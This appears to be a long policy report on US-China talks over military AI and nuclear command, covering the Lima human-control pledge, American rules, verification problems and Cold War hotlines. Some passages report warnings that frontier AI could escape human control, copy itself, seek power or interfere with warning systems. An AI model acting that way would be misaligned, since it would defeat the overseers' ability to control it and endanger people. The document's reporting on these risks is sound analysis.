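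The demand is convenient for Beijing, but China also has an obvious reason to make it, since it has a sixth as many warheads as the United States. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by the Australian university UTS (2025), thinks China is also using the no-first-use proposal to get the United States to acknowledge mutual vulnerability. This means accepting that each country could devastate the other even after being struck first, and that neither missile defences nor a disarming attack could prevent this. American governments have avoided saying so about China, partly because allies such as Japan might doubt that Washington would risk its own cities for them.

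China is also suspicious of risk reduction as Americans usually describe it. According to the white paper's text in China Daily, nuclear powers differ so much that no measure suits them all, and it is hypocritical to create crises while calling for lower nuclear risks. On this view, a hotline could make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, when Beijing would prefer them to stay away. American officials would reply that accidents can happen whoever is to blame for the tension. Both points are reasonable, but a hotline would be easier to arrange than the change in American military policy that China prefers, provided someone is willing to answer it.

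China's smaller arsenal also gives it a reason for secrecy. CSIS estimates that fewer than 30 Chinese warheads might survive an American first strike, and that number could fall if Beijing disclosed where its weapons were or how ready they were to fire. The United States could disclose far more and still be sure of retaliating. Secrecy about software matters to China for the same reason, because describing what AI does in its warning system might reveal how close the country is to launch on warning. This argument for secrecy will weaken as the arsenal approaches 1,000 warheads. China does share some information, such as advance notice of an intercontinental missile test in September 2024. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* describes its approach to transparency as selective.

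Beijing does not simply want to buy more American chips. In May the US Commerce Department reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering, and Washington would take a share of the revenue. Fudan's researchers wrote later that month that Nvidia had delivered none. In November Bessent said China was still ordering few because it was trying to build its own.

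Beijing seems to want an end to new restrictions above all. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China "needs to stop this spiral" of controls. The Fudan researchers call chips the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity in the AI talks. The Chinese government would agree to very little if it applied that test strictly, but it accepted the human-control pledge in 2024 while strict chip controls were in force.

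Xi told Trump in May that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries and that mishandling it could bring "clashes and even conflicts", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). In November Trump repeated that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Beijing would like him to say that the United States opposes it, as Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* explains.

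### China's fear of losing control

Chinese officials have their own reasons to worry about AI. A safety framework issued in September 2024 under the country's internet regulator said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A 2025 revision added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. The article also reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten Chinese infrastructure.

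On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that went further. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. It also says that AI military command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict, dangers much like those described in the earlier sections.

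*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. It adds that some may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. That caution is sensible, since the essay does not call for slower AI development. But the journal's editors probably would not print a warning about human survival if the leadership considered the subject foolish, and Xi had said in July that AI must always remain under human control.

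The essay's advice is less encouraging for anyone who wants early talks on nuclear weapons. It argues that unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs of countries have damaged trust, which has made cooperation on military AI difficult. It recommends building trust first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A government that followed this order would reach nuclear command and control near the end.

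### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

In Beijing in May, the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Nuclear strategists usually use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side would see an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) finds that people in Washington often use the phrase to mean reducing risk between rivals, while Beijing has given it a much broader political meaning.

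Xi's definition has four parts: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and a peace that both sides can expect to last. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, tied it to respect for the country's "core interests", above all Taiwan. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) repeats the phrase but adds "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Liu notes that the fact sheet focuses mainly on trade and does not mention Taiwan.

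By November the two governments' wording had become more similar. Xi spoke of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The phrase puts the Chinese term "respect" before the American terms "fairness" and "reciprocity". The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan, but its contents are unknown.

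The two governments' different definitions of strategic stability could cause trouble if Trump approved more weapons for Taiwan. Americans could say that the sale did not affect the nuclear balance and so did not disturb strategic stability. China could call it a breach of the agreement and suspend talks. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) proposes that Washington define stability as the absence of Chinese coercion. Each government would then define stability by the other's behaviour, and could treat talks on nuclear danger as a reward for good behaviour.

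### Why China stopped the nuclear talks

The nuclear talks of November 2023 disappointed both governments. A senior American official complained that Washington had learned nothing new about China's forces. The Chinese apparently saw no sign that Washington would stop treating their country as a strategic competitor, according to *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024). In January 2024 a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to American ideas on reducing risk, SpaceWar reports.

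On 17 July the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it would hold off on another round of talks, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages, worth just over $1 billion in total, that Washington had approved since the November meeting: $300 million and $75 million of military electronics, $300 million of aircraft parts, and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target. In April Congress had also provided $2 billion to help finance Taiwanese arms purchases.

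The last two packages came in June, which supports Beijing's explanation. But by then China had already gone eight months without agreeing to a second round. It also sent a delegation to the AI talks in Geneva in May, a month after Congress approved the $2 billion, and Xi agreed to the human-control pledge in November. Arms sales to Taiwan did not stop China from discussing AI or nuclear decisions when it saw a benefit.

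Kulacki, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks other grievances mattered too, including tariffs, technology controls and American military activity near China. He also points to unofficial talks in Shanghai in March 2024. The Chinese participants promised that China would not use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan, but they seem to have disliked the response. One who had attended such meetings for years said he had "lost heart". Kulacki thinks it highly likely that reports of the meeting influenced the decision in July. That is a reasonable inference, because the Chinese team included a former head of the country's nuclear weapons laboratory who still advised its leaders.

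The most likely explanation is that China expected little from talks in which the main American request was for more openness. The arms sales then gave it a reason to refuse and a way to blame Washington. If China did not value the talks, it gave up little by ending them to make a political point.

The State Department replied at the time that tying nuclear talks to arms sales undermined strategic stability, as Americans use the term. It was right about the practical problem, because talks that stop whenever the dispute over Taiwan worsens will tend to stop when they are most needed.

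Washington has since made a similar link. Trump said in May that he was holding back an arms package for Taiwan, which Reuters valued at $14 billion, and that its approval "depends on China". He called the package a very good negotiating chip. It was still under White House review in September, according to Harding. If Trump eventually approves it, Beijing may feel cheated and could suspend the AI Dialogue, even if nobody had linked the sale to AI.

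### The case against talking

Many American sceptics think China joins such talks for reasons other than safety. According to Fudan's researchers, several Washington institutions believe Beijing wants to delay the separation of the two countries' technology industries and buy time to catch up. The researchers also report that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, thinks technology talks with China have long produced plenty of process but little substance. Liu, who does not oppose talks, agrees that Xi wants time and says he also wants recognition.

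Talks can give China more time only if the United States holds something back because of them. Since the talks resumed, Washington has tightened some of its chip controls, although it also approved the H200 sales in May. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom the Fudan researchers count among the hawks, thinks AI safety talks can help relations as long as the United States also tightens its controls. This is more an argument about chips than one against talking. Xi does gain status from being treated as Washington's equal, and Liu warns that American allies may fear decisions made without them. Both drawbacks seem worth accepting if the talks actually reduce the chance of nuclear war.

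A more serious concern is that talks could reveal sensitive information. If the United States described how its software filters missile warnings, that could help China fool the software. China has the same reason not to describe its own system. But a pledge about who makes the final decision to use nuclear weapons, or a hotline for reporting accidents, would reveal far less than a technical discussion of sensors.

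Kulacki responds to the charge of bad faith by pointing to the Chinese delegation in Shanghai, which had 17 members and insisted on a session for young scholars. He sees this as an investment in future arms control. China could equally have been training people to study the Americans, although the talks can only do good if each side understands what the other fears.

Harding makes the best case that the United States offers concessions and gets only words in return. He argues that Washington should avoid giving up lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains, and should be wary of new trade arrangements until China keeps its existing promises. He writes that by September, Chinese soybean purchases had only recently picked up, and the sale of Boeing aircraft agreed in May was reportedly falling apart.

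The human-control pledge is a good counterexample, because Biden obtained it after refusing to trade chip controls for Chinese safety commitments. The pledge may be worth little, but it was not a bad bargain, since he gave up nothing for it. Harding's warning applies much better to Taiwan. The delayed package consists mainly of air- and missile-defence interceptors, and Taiwan might be easier to attack without them. If Trump gave them up for a statement on AI, he could easily raise the risk of nuclear war by more than the statement lowered it. There is no public sign that he has offered such a trade.

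Some Chinese experts have the opposite complaint. The Shanghai participant who lost heart thought the United States had finished mobilising against China and that it was too late to avoid an arms race. On this view, American officials ask for openness and calm while they continue to restrict China's access to chips and to arm Taiwan, so China makes concessions and gets only words in return.

A third worry is that an agreement could make people feel safer than they are. Harding doubts that guardrails will meaningfully constrain China if nobody can verify or enforce them. They could do harm if American planners trusted them and stopped preparing for a Chinese system that reacts automatically. There is little sign of this so far. Military planners rarely trust a rival's promises, and a year after the human-control pledge the Pentagon was still reporting in detail on China's progress towards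 launching on warning.

A misunderstanding about what the other side has agreed to seems more likely. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting lacks Bessent's rule about military operations. If a software error caused Chinese drones to attack an American ship, an American official who believed Bessent's version might conclude that a Chinese commander must have ordered the attack. A joint written text would reduce this danger.

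Supporters of talks often answer these objections by pointing to the Cold War. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, calls for the pragmatism that produced the nuclear treaties of that period. The history does show that rivals can reach agreements without trusting each other. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon ordered the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Later that month he went to Moscow and signed the first agreements limiting the two countries' strategic weapons. The mining gave the Soviet leaders a strong reason to cancel his visit, but they went ahead because they wanted the agreements.

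In 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks with the United States on medium-range missiles when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and the two countries did not resume nuclear negotiations until 1985. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had an arsenal comparable to the American one, so it could accept limits and some openness without fearing that it would lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. China does not yet have a comparable arsenal. Beijing has accepted a promise about who decides on a launch but still refuses a count of its warheads, perhaps because the promise reveals much less.

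## The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use

The pledge Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 is a single sentence. American officials had worked towards it for about two years. It commits the United States to less than the country had already promised on its own.

### How the promise became narrower

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of its nuclear policy, pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A human is in the loop if a machine can't take the next step until a person acts. A human "on the loop" watches a machine that goes ahead unless that person stops it.

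The word "informing" made the American promise broad. Warning officers, intelligence analysts and military advisers all inform a president's decision, so the promise also required a person to take part in the critical steps of their work, though it did not bar AI from those steps.

The same idea appears in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty three months before the review came out. The paper opens by reaffirming a January 2022 statement in which all three, along with China and Russia, agreed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. The January statement did not mention human control, so the three Western governments were adding a commitment that China and Russia had not made.

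In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the State Department, said publicly that Washington had made a "clear and strong" commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear use and "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to the news site Asia Financial. Xi agreed six months later, the first time China had made such a statement, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

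In the White House account of the Lima meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The version Xi accepted leaves out both "informing" and "executing". China's foreign ministry published closely matching language, so the two governments have had no public dispute about what their presidents agreed. According to the American account, the leaders also thought their countries should develop other military uses of AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a description almost any army would give of its own programmes.

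Neither government has explained why the nuclear wording shrank. A summit text has little room for detail, and Beijing may also have been unwilling to promise anything about a warning system it was still building and did not want to describe.

The sentence on nuclear use does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", although the sentences around it do. This is probably an advantage, because the pledge rules out a launch by a simple rule-based program as clearly as one by a neural network, and nobody has to argue about whether a particular program counts as AI.

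### What changed in Shenzhen

The understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 covers more kinds of military action than the Lima pledge but requires less human control. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let the technology be "autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

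The first half of that statement can't be meant quite literally, because it would then require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, and American policy does not require this. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, summarised by the Department of Defense, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that lacks a clear definition, as Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The administration also wants many more such weapons. On 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to supply them, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The administration probably does intend to observe the second half of the statement, about major military actions.

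A nuclear strike is a major military action by any definition, so Bessent's version at least repeats the core of the Lima pledge. But an officer can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for example by switching a system on or reading its output aloud. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

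Xi said in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. That statement is about controlling a technology, while the Lima pledge was about controlling the decision to use nuclear weapons. Humans can have one kind of control without the other. A program that obeys every instruction and only makes recommendations is under human control, but if a general follows all of them without thinking, the decision isn't really. A company's AI agent could also escape onto the internet, and so out of human control, without ever gaining access to a weapon.

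Xi had already called for AI to be "always under human control" earlier in the year, before the Shenzhen meeting, and asked for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep it so, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The phrase also appears in the title of Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, an article on the September summit. It seems to be Xi's standard wording for AI in general. The Chinese leadership would probably have chosen new words for a new concession on military operations in November. The foreign ministry's account of the meeting also does not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes.

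The Lima sentence is still the better commitment because it names nuclear weapons and both governments published it. So far, only Bessent has vouched for his version. It would be a valuable addition if Beijing confirmed it, because a war over Taiwan would probably start with conventional operations.

### The American rules behind the pledge

A promise between presidents has more effect when a government also writes it into its own rules. The United States had two such rules by the end of 2024, but one of them no longer exists.

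In October 2024, three weeks before Lima, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. A framework published with it banned government agencies from using AI in certain ways, including removing the human from the steps that inform or execute a president's nuclear decision. The ban turned the promise of the 2022 review into an instruction. Trump withdrew the framework on 5 June 2026, after 19 months. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the American privacy group EPIC, confirms that the old framework had prohibited certain uses.

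Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster, makes commanders responsible for how they use it, and requires systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. A system that acted first and let a person intervene afterwards could meet that definition, even though intervention would come too late if the system had launched a missile.

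The memorandum also ordered a classified annex and an update of the directive on autonomous weapons, both within 90 days, by early September. The annex may well contain a nuclear rule much like the old one, but Chinese planners wouldn't be able to read it. No updated directive appears to be public.

Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, two former American officials, assessed the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Both approve of making people in the chain of command answer for what AI does. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts whether others will trust this administration to carry out a policy of responsible use. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main elements into law to make the commitment more credible.

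Congress had already done a little of this for nuclear weapons in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, passed a few weeks after Lima. The section is still law, since a president can't repeal a statute by memorandum. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an unofficial copy of the text, it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards Congress named are the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The part about messages is useful because AI can now imitate a voice or forge a document convincingly, and if a crew accepted a false order, the president's decision would be irrelevant.

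But Congress wrote "should", set no penalty and created no inspector. It also began the section by welcoming AI in early warning, strategic communications and planning. Encode, a campaign group, helped to develop the provision. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the provision as keeping final authorisation under human control while allowing AI in warning. The statute's wording differs slightly, in that it protects the human acts that carry out a president's order, on the assumption that the president, and not a program, gave it.

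Congress could set a firmer rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang reports that the committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed the same month. The House version is vaguer and leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain.

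Such a law would matter more now because Hegseth instructed the Pentagon in January 2026 to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If a company can't forbid a use by contract, the limits have to come from the government's own rules, and the published nuclear rule is currently a statement of what should happen.

There is no sign that American practice has changed, and nobody in government has publicly proposed taking people out of nuclear decisions. But the public evidence that humans remain in control is weaker than when Biden agreed to the pledge, and Beijing has to rely mostly on public evidence.

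### Which steps the words cover

A nuclear decision involves several steps before and after a leader chooses. The table shows the steps at which each text requires a person to take part. This requirement does not by itself exclude AI from those steps.

| Step | US policy of 2022 | Lima pledge, 2024 | Section 1638 | Bessent's account, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a missile launch | Yes, where critical | No | No | Probably not |
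| Judging whether the attack is real | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Choosing targets and drawing up options | Yes, where critical | No | No | Unclear |
| Advising the leader | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Deciding to fire | Yes | Yes | Takes it for granted | Yes |
| Sending and carrying out the order | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Probably |

The Lima pledge clearly forbids a system that launches missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack. But it allows both governments to use AI to classify missile warnings, rank targets and summarise intelligence for their leaders, which seem to be the uses most likely to contribute to a nuclear war.

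The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to ensure its forces would retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, someone in authority had to activate it in a crisis, and a few officers in a protected bunker still had to send the launch order. A government could build a version without the officers. Its leader would switch the system on when war seemed close, and it would order the launch itself if it detected nuclear explosions and could no longer reach headquarters.

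The Lima sentence doesn't settle whether a system that launches missiles automatically under preset conditions would break the pledge. The government could say that a human had made the decision in advance, with conditions attached. Critics would answer that no human controlled the decision when the missiles were launched. Section 1638 comes closer to settling the matter for the United States, because it calls for positive human action to execute the order, and such a system would fire without any.

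The pledge also does not specify which human decides. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike could authorise regional commanders to launch on their own. This would keep machines out of the decision entirely, but it might be more dangerous than a well-guarded central system, since any one of several officers could launch by mistake. China has traditionally kept its nuclear forces under very tight central control, so it is unlikely to do this soon. But automation and delegation solve the same problem for a state that fears a surprise attack, so a promise not to automate makes delegation somewhat more attractive.

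### How the pledge could lower the risk

The pledge's most direct benefit is less fear of an automatic response. Suppose that in a war over Taiwan, American commanders want to destroy a Chinese radar that guides air defences and may also warn of missile attack. If they believed that losing the radar could set off an automatic launch, they might leave it alone, or they might decide that they had to destroy China's missiles first, which would be far worse. A person in charge on the Chinese side could at least wait, ask questions or make a phone call. Chatham House credits the 2024 statement with reducing concern that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions.

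The pledge also makes one threat harder to use. A weaker state might announce an automatic system to convince its enemy that even a successful surprise attack would bring retaliation. Xi could still do this, but he would first have to retract a public statement.

The pledge gives officials in each government a reason to refuse if an American contractor or a Chinese weapons institute proposes automatic launch, because their own president ruled it out. This barrier is probably stronger in China, where an officer has little to gain from contradicting Xi. In the United States, Biden made the pledge shortly before leaving office. Trump has neither repeated nor rejected it, and his withdrawal of the October 2024 framework shows how quickly an administration can undo its predecessor's restrictions.

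Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the pledge an important first step, and Chatham House says the pledge's greatest value may be in showing that agreement was possible. That benefit depends on a second step, but in the two years since Lima the governments have announced no joint definition of human control and no meeting to work one out.

### Whether it forbids anything that anyone wanted

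Sceptics can fairly say that the pledge forbids something nobody planned to do. Shanahan found no sign in 2025 that any nuclear state planned to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither an American president nor China's ruling party is likely to want to share that authority with a computer. The two sides gave up nothing, which may explain why they could agree while quarrelling over chips and Taiwan.

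This argument is mostly right about 2024, which means the pledge can't have lowered the risk much so far. It is less convincing about the 2030s. If China comes to rely on launch on warning, its leaders could have a minute or less to respond to missiles from a nearby submarine. Its planners might then want an automatic option, particularly if software had a long record of performing well in exercises. It is easiest to get countries to make a promise before they have a reason to break it. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit before either had done so, and neither has openly done so since.

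But the Lima pledge is weaker than this comparison suggests. The 1967 agreement is a treaty that both countries ratified, and a government that wanted to leave it would have to give notice. The pledge is a sentence in two summaries of a meeting, and it can lapse if the next few presidents don't mention it.

### Whether a human is a safeguard

A more serious objection is that a person who only approves a machine's recommendation adds very little. The leader's decision depends on information from other people and from software. If a model has classified the alarm as real, predicted where the missiles will land and ranked one response first, a president with three minutes to decide may have no basis for disagreeing, yet his approval would still satisfy the pledge.

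How much protection a person adds depends on how often they accept wrong advice. In a hypothetical example, a warning system wrongly tells a leader once every 50 years that an attack is under way and recommends an immediate launch. A leader who accepted such advice 8% of the time, about as often as West Point cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft, would launch by mistake about once every 600 years. A leader who accepted it 90% of the time would do so about once every 56 years, or eleven times as often, even though both leaders comply with the pledge equally well.

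Human control is a safeguard because a person may say no, but the pledge does nothing to make that more likely. That depends on whether the leader has time, whether anyone can show him evidence the AI system has not already processed, and whether the officers around him have ever practised questioning its output. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also thinks researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war, and should develop them before a disaster forces them to.

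The objection goes too far if it means that a human adds nothing. In 1983 Petrov doubted a warning that an automatic system would have acted on. People can also consider facts that a warning program can't, such as the absence of a dispute serious enough to explain an attack. A leader who might refuse to launch is clearly better than a system that can't refuse, even if he refuses less often than one would hope.

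The American rules suggest what a fuller definition might include. The Senate committee's draft would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. Those requirements concern conventional weapons, but the record-keeping rule has a counterpart in nuclear warning. A warning system could show the officer which sensor readings led to its judgment, so that the officer could check them against a second source. The 2022 wording would also help, since it would at least extend the pledge to the people who inform a president. China has never publicly accepted that wording, and the United States has since dropped the rule that applied it to AI.

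### Why software is hard to inspect

Neither government can easily tell whether the other is keeping the pledge. Arms-control agreements usually cover things that are large, slow to build and easy to count. Outside researchers found China's new silo fields in commercial satellite images in 2021, years before most of the silos held missiles. Under New START, American inspectors could visit a Russian base, choose a missile and count its warheads.

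Software can't be verified in a similar way. A satellite can't photograph it, and technicians could replace a program an hour after the inspectors left. Changing one setting might turn a program that offers advice into one that launches missiles. Even the developers of a neural network can't work out from its stored numbers how it will behave in every situation, so they have to rely on tests. To judge a warning system, inspectors would also have to learn enough about it to know how to fool it.

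Human control also depends partly on officers' habits. An inspector could confirm that an officer has to turn a key to launch a weapon, but not that the officer would ever refuse.

A promise that nobody can check should change a rival's beliefs only slightly. Suppose American planners think there is a 10% chance that China has an automatic launch system. A government with such a system could easily sign the pledge anyway, so suppose it would be 90% as likely to sign as an honest one. By Bayes' theorem, the pledge should lower the planners' estimate from 10% to about 9%. If China instead passed a test that every honest government would pass and only one in five dishonest ones could, the estimate would fall to about 2%. The pledge may still influence what China builds, as described above, but it is weak evidence of what China has already built.

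No available test would be that good for software alone. Several kinds of partial evidence might still help.

Publishing doctrine is the easiest way to make the pledge more credible. A government can break a published rule in secret, but it also has to train thousands of people, and it is awkward to teach them something that contradicts its public position. The United States' published doctrine supported the pledge better in 2024 than it does now. China could match the American texts without revealing how its satellites work, by stating in its next white paper that people must judge every missile warning as well as make the final decision.

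A rival would learn more from a description of launch procedures. The United States requires two officers to act together to launch a land-based missile, and public knowledge of this rule has not harmed US security. China has disclosed far less about how an order passes from its leaders to a missile crew. An outline of who has to act, and at how many points, would show where a machine could or could not take over. Foreign intelligence services could also check its specific claims against what they learn by other means, so giving a false account would be riskier.

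Demonstrations have limited value because a government would choose what to show. Visitors who watched a crew refuse a simulated order that lacked the proper code would learn only that the equipment can work this way. Inspecting hardware would be more convincing. If a launch circuit includes a switch that only a hand can close, with no connection to any network, replacing the software would not bypass it. An engineer could examine such a switch without seeing any code, but would still have to trust that the other launch sites have the same one. Neither country is likely to let the other's engineers near a working launch site any time soon.

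Each country could also review its own systems and publish some of the results. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a review for which it surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four of the 10 projects said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of the 10 posts it was allowed to fill.

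None of this concerned nuclear weapons, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But several projects fell short of the principles in a 2021 memo, even though people in the Pentagon understood those principles to be important. A large bureaucracy could easily fall short of a one-sentence pledge by two presidents in the same way, without anyone deciding to break it.

The audit is also believable because its findings embarrassed the government that published them. Beijing would learn more from a similar report on nuclear command and control, with the technical details removed, than from another assurance from Washington. The evidence for such a report may be getting easier to collect. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the Pentagon has since September required software teams to record which AI models and significant datasets they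 used to generate or test their code, and to have a person approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function. If teams working on nuclear systems keep such records, an auditor with security clearance could find out where they had used AI and publish a short conclusion.

China has no comparable public auditor of its armed forces, and American officials would give little weight to a favourable report from the Chinese military about itself. A private review could still be useful, because Chinese engineers might find a program that had come to influence warnings more than its designers intended. Fixing it would make an accident less likely even if Washington never heard about it.

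For decades, China's practice of storing warheads away from its missiles was a better guarantee of human control than any of these pledges. Many people had to spend hours moving and fitting the warheads before a launch, so a software error alone could not have caused one. Foreign satellites also had some chance of seeing the preparations. The United States has kept hundreds of missiles ready to fire since the 1960s and offers no such assurance. China will have to stop storing warheads separately for any missile it wants to launch on warning.

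## Hotlines and warnings about AI incidents

The human-control pledge covers who decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but that person also needs to know what is happening. If a warning satellite's data fails during a crisis with China, the quickest way for an American officer to learn whether China caused it may be to ask. Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) defines a hotline as a quick link between heads of state, meant to reduce the danger of accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 and kept it open even when relations were very bad. Washington and Beijing have had one since 1998, but Chinese officials have often been hard to reach just after an incident.

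### How the US–Soviet lines worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A tougher message arrived before they had finished drafting a reply. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 to set up a direct communications link.

The link carried text rather than speech, so nobody had to judge a tone of voice or rely on a hurried interpreter. Each government wrote in its own language and the other side translated. Operators encrypted each message with a tape of random characters used only once. Each government delivered its tapes through its embassy in the other's capital, so a message that decoded properly almost certainly came from the other government. Operators also sent a test message every hour. The annex to the memorandum, which the Federation of American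 Scientists reproduces, specifies the circuits and what to do if the main cable fails.

Each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its own leader, but the memorandum set no deadline for a reply. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, Washington wanted to reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation. The U.S. Department of State explains that in 1984 the two sides agreed to add fax machines, which let leaders exchange maps and charts.

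Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* dates the first use of the US–Soviet hotline to the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson told Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin that the American aircraft flying towards it were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing in Syria, and Johnson sent the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting stopped that day, but it is hard to tell how much the messages contributed.

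A second agreement, in 1971, listed some of the events that required a warning. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* acknowledges that a technical fault, a human failure or a misread incident could start a nuclear war "despite the most elaborate precautions". Each side must notify the other immediately if an unexplained nuclear incident, or an unidentified object on its warning system, creates a risk of war, according to PNND, a network of legislators concerned with nuclear disarmament. Urgent messages go over the hotline, according to FAS's *Accidents Measures Agreement*. The third article also covers signs of interference with warning systems or their communications, which would clearly include an AI agent inside such a system. The United States and China have published no equivalent agreement.

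There is little evidence that governments obey such a rule when doing so would embarrass them. The United States seems not to have used the hotline to warn Moscow in November 1979, when a training tape put American forces on alert, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter a few days later. Moscow kept its own false alarm of 1983 secret for years. Officers resolved both alarms quickly, so a message might not have helped much, but neither government wanted to tell its rival that it had nearly made a terrible mistake.

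The incidents-at-sea agreement of 1972 has a better record. It required American and Soviet ships and aircraft to keep a safe distance, signal what they were about to do and refrain from simulating attacks on each other. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met each year to review them. By the usual American count, serious incidents fell from about 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by 1974. Relations were improving anyway, which may explain some of the fall. But relations were very tense during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, and the two fleets operated close together then without a serious collision. Naval officers ran the system and had a personal interest in avoiding collisions.

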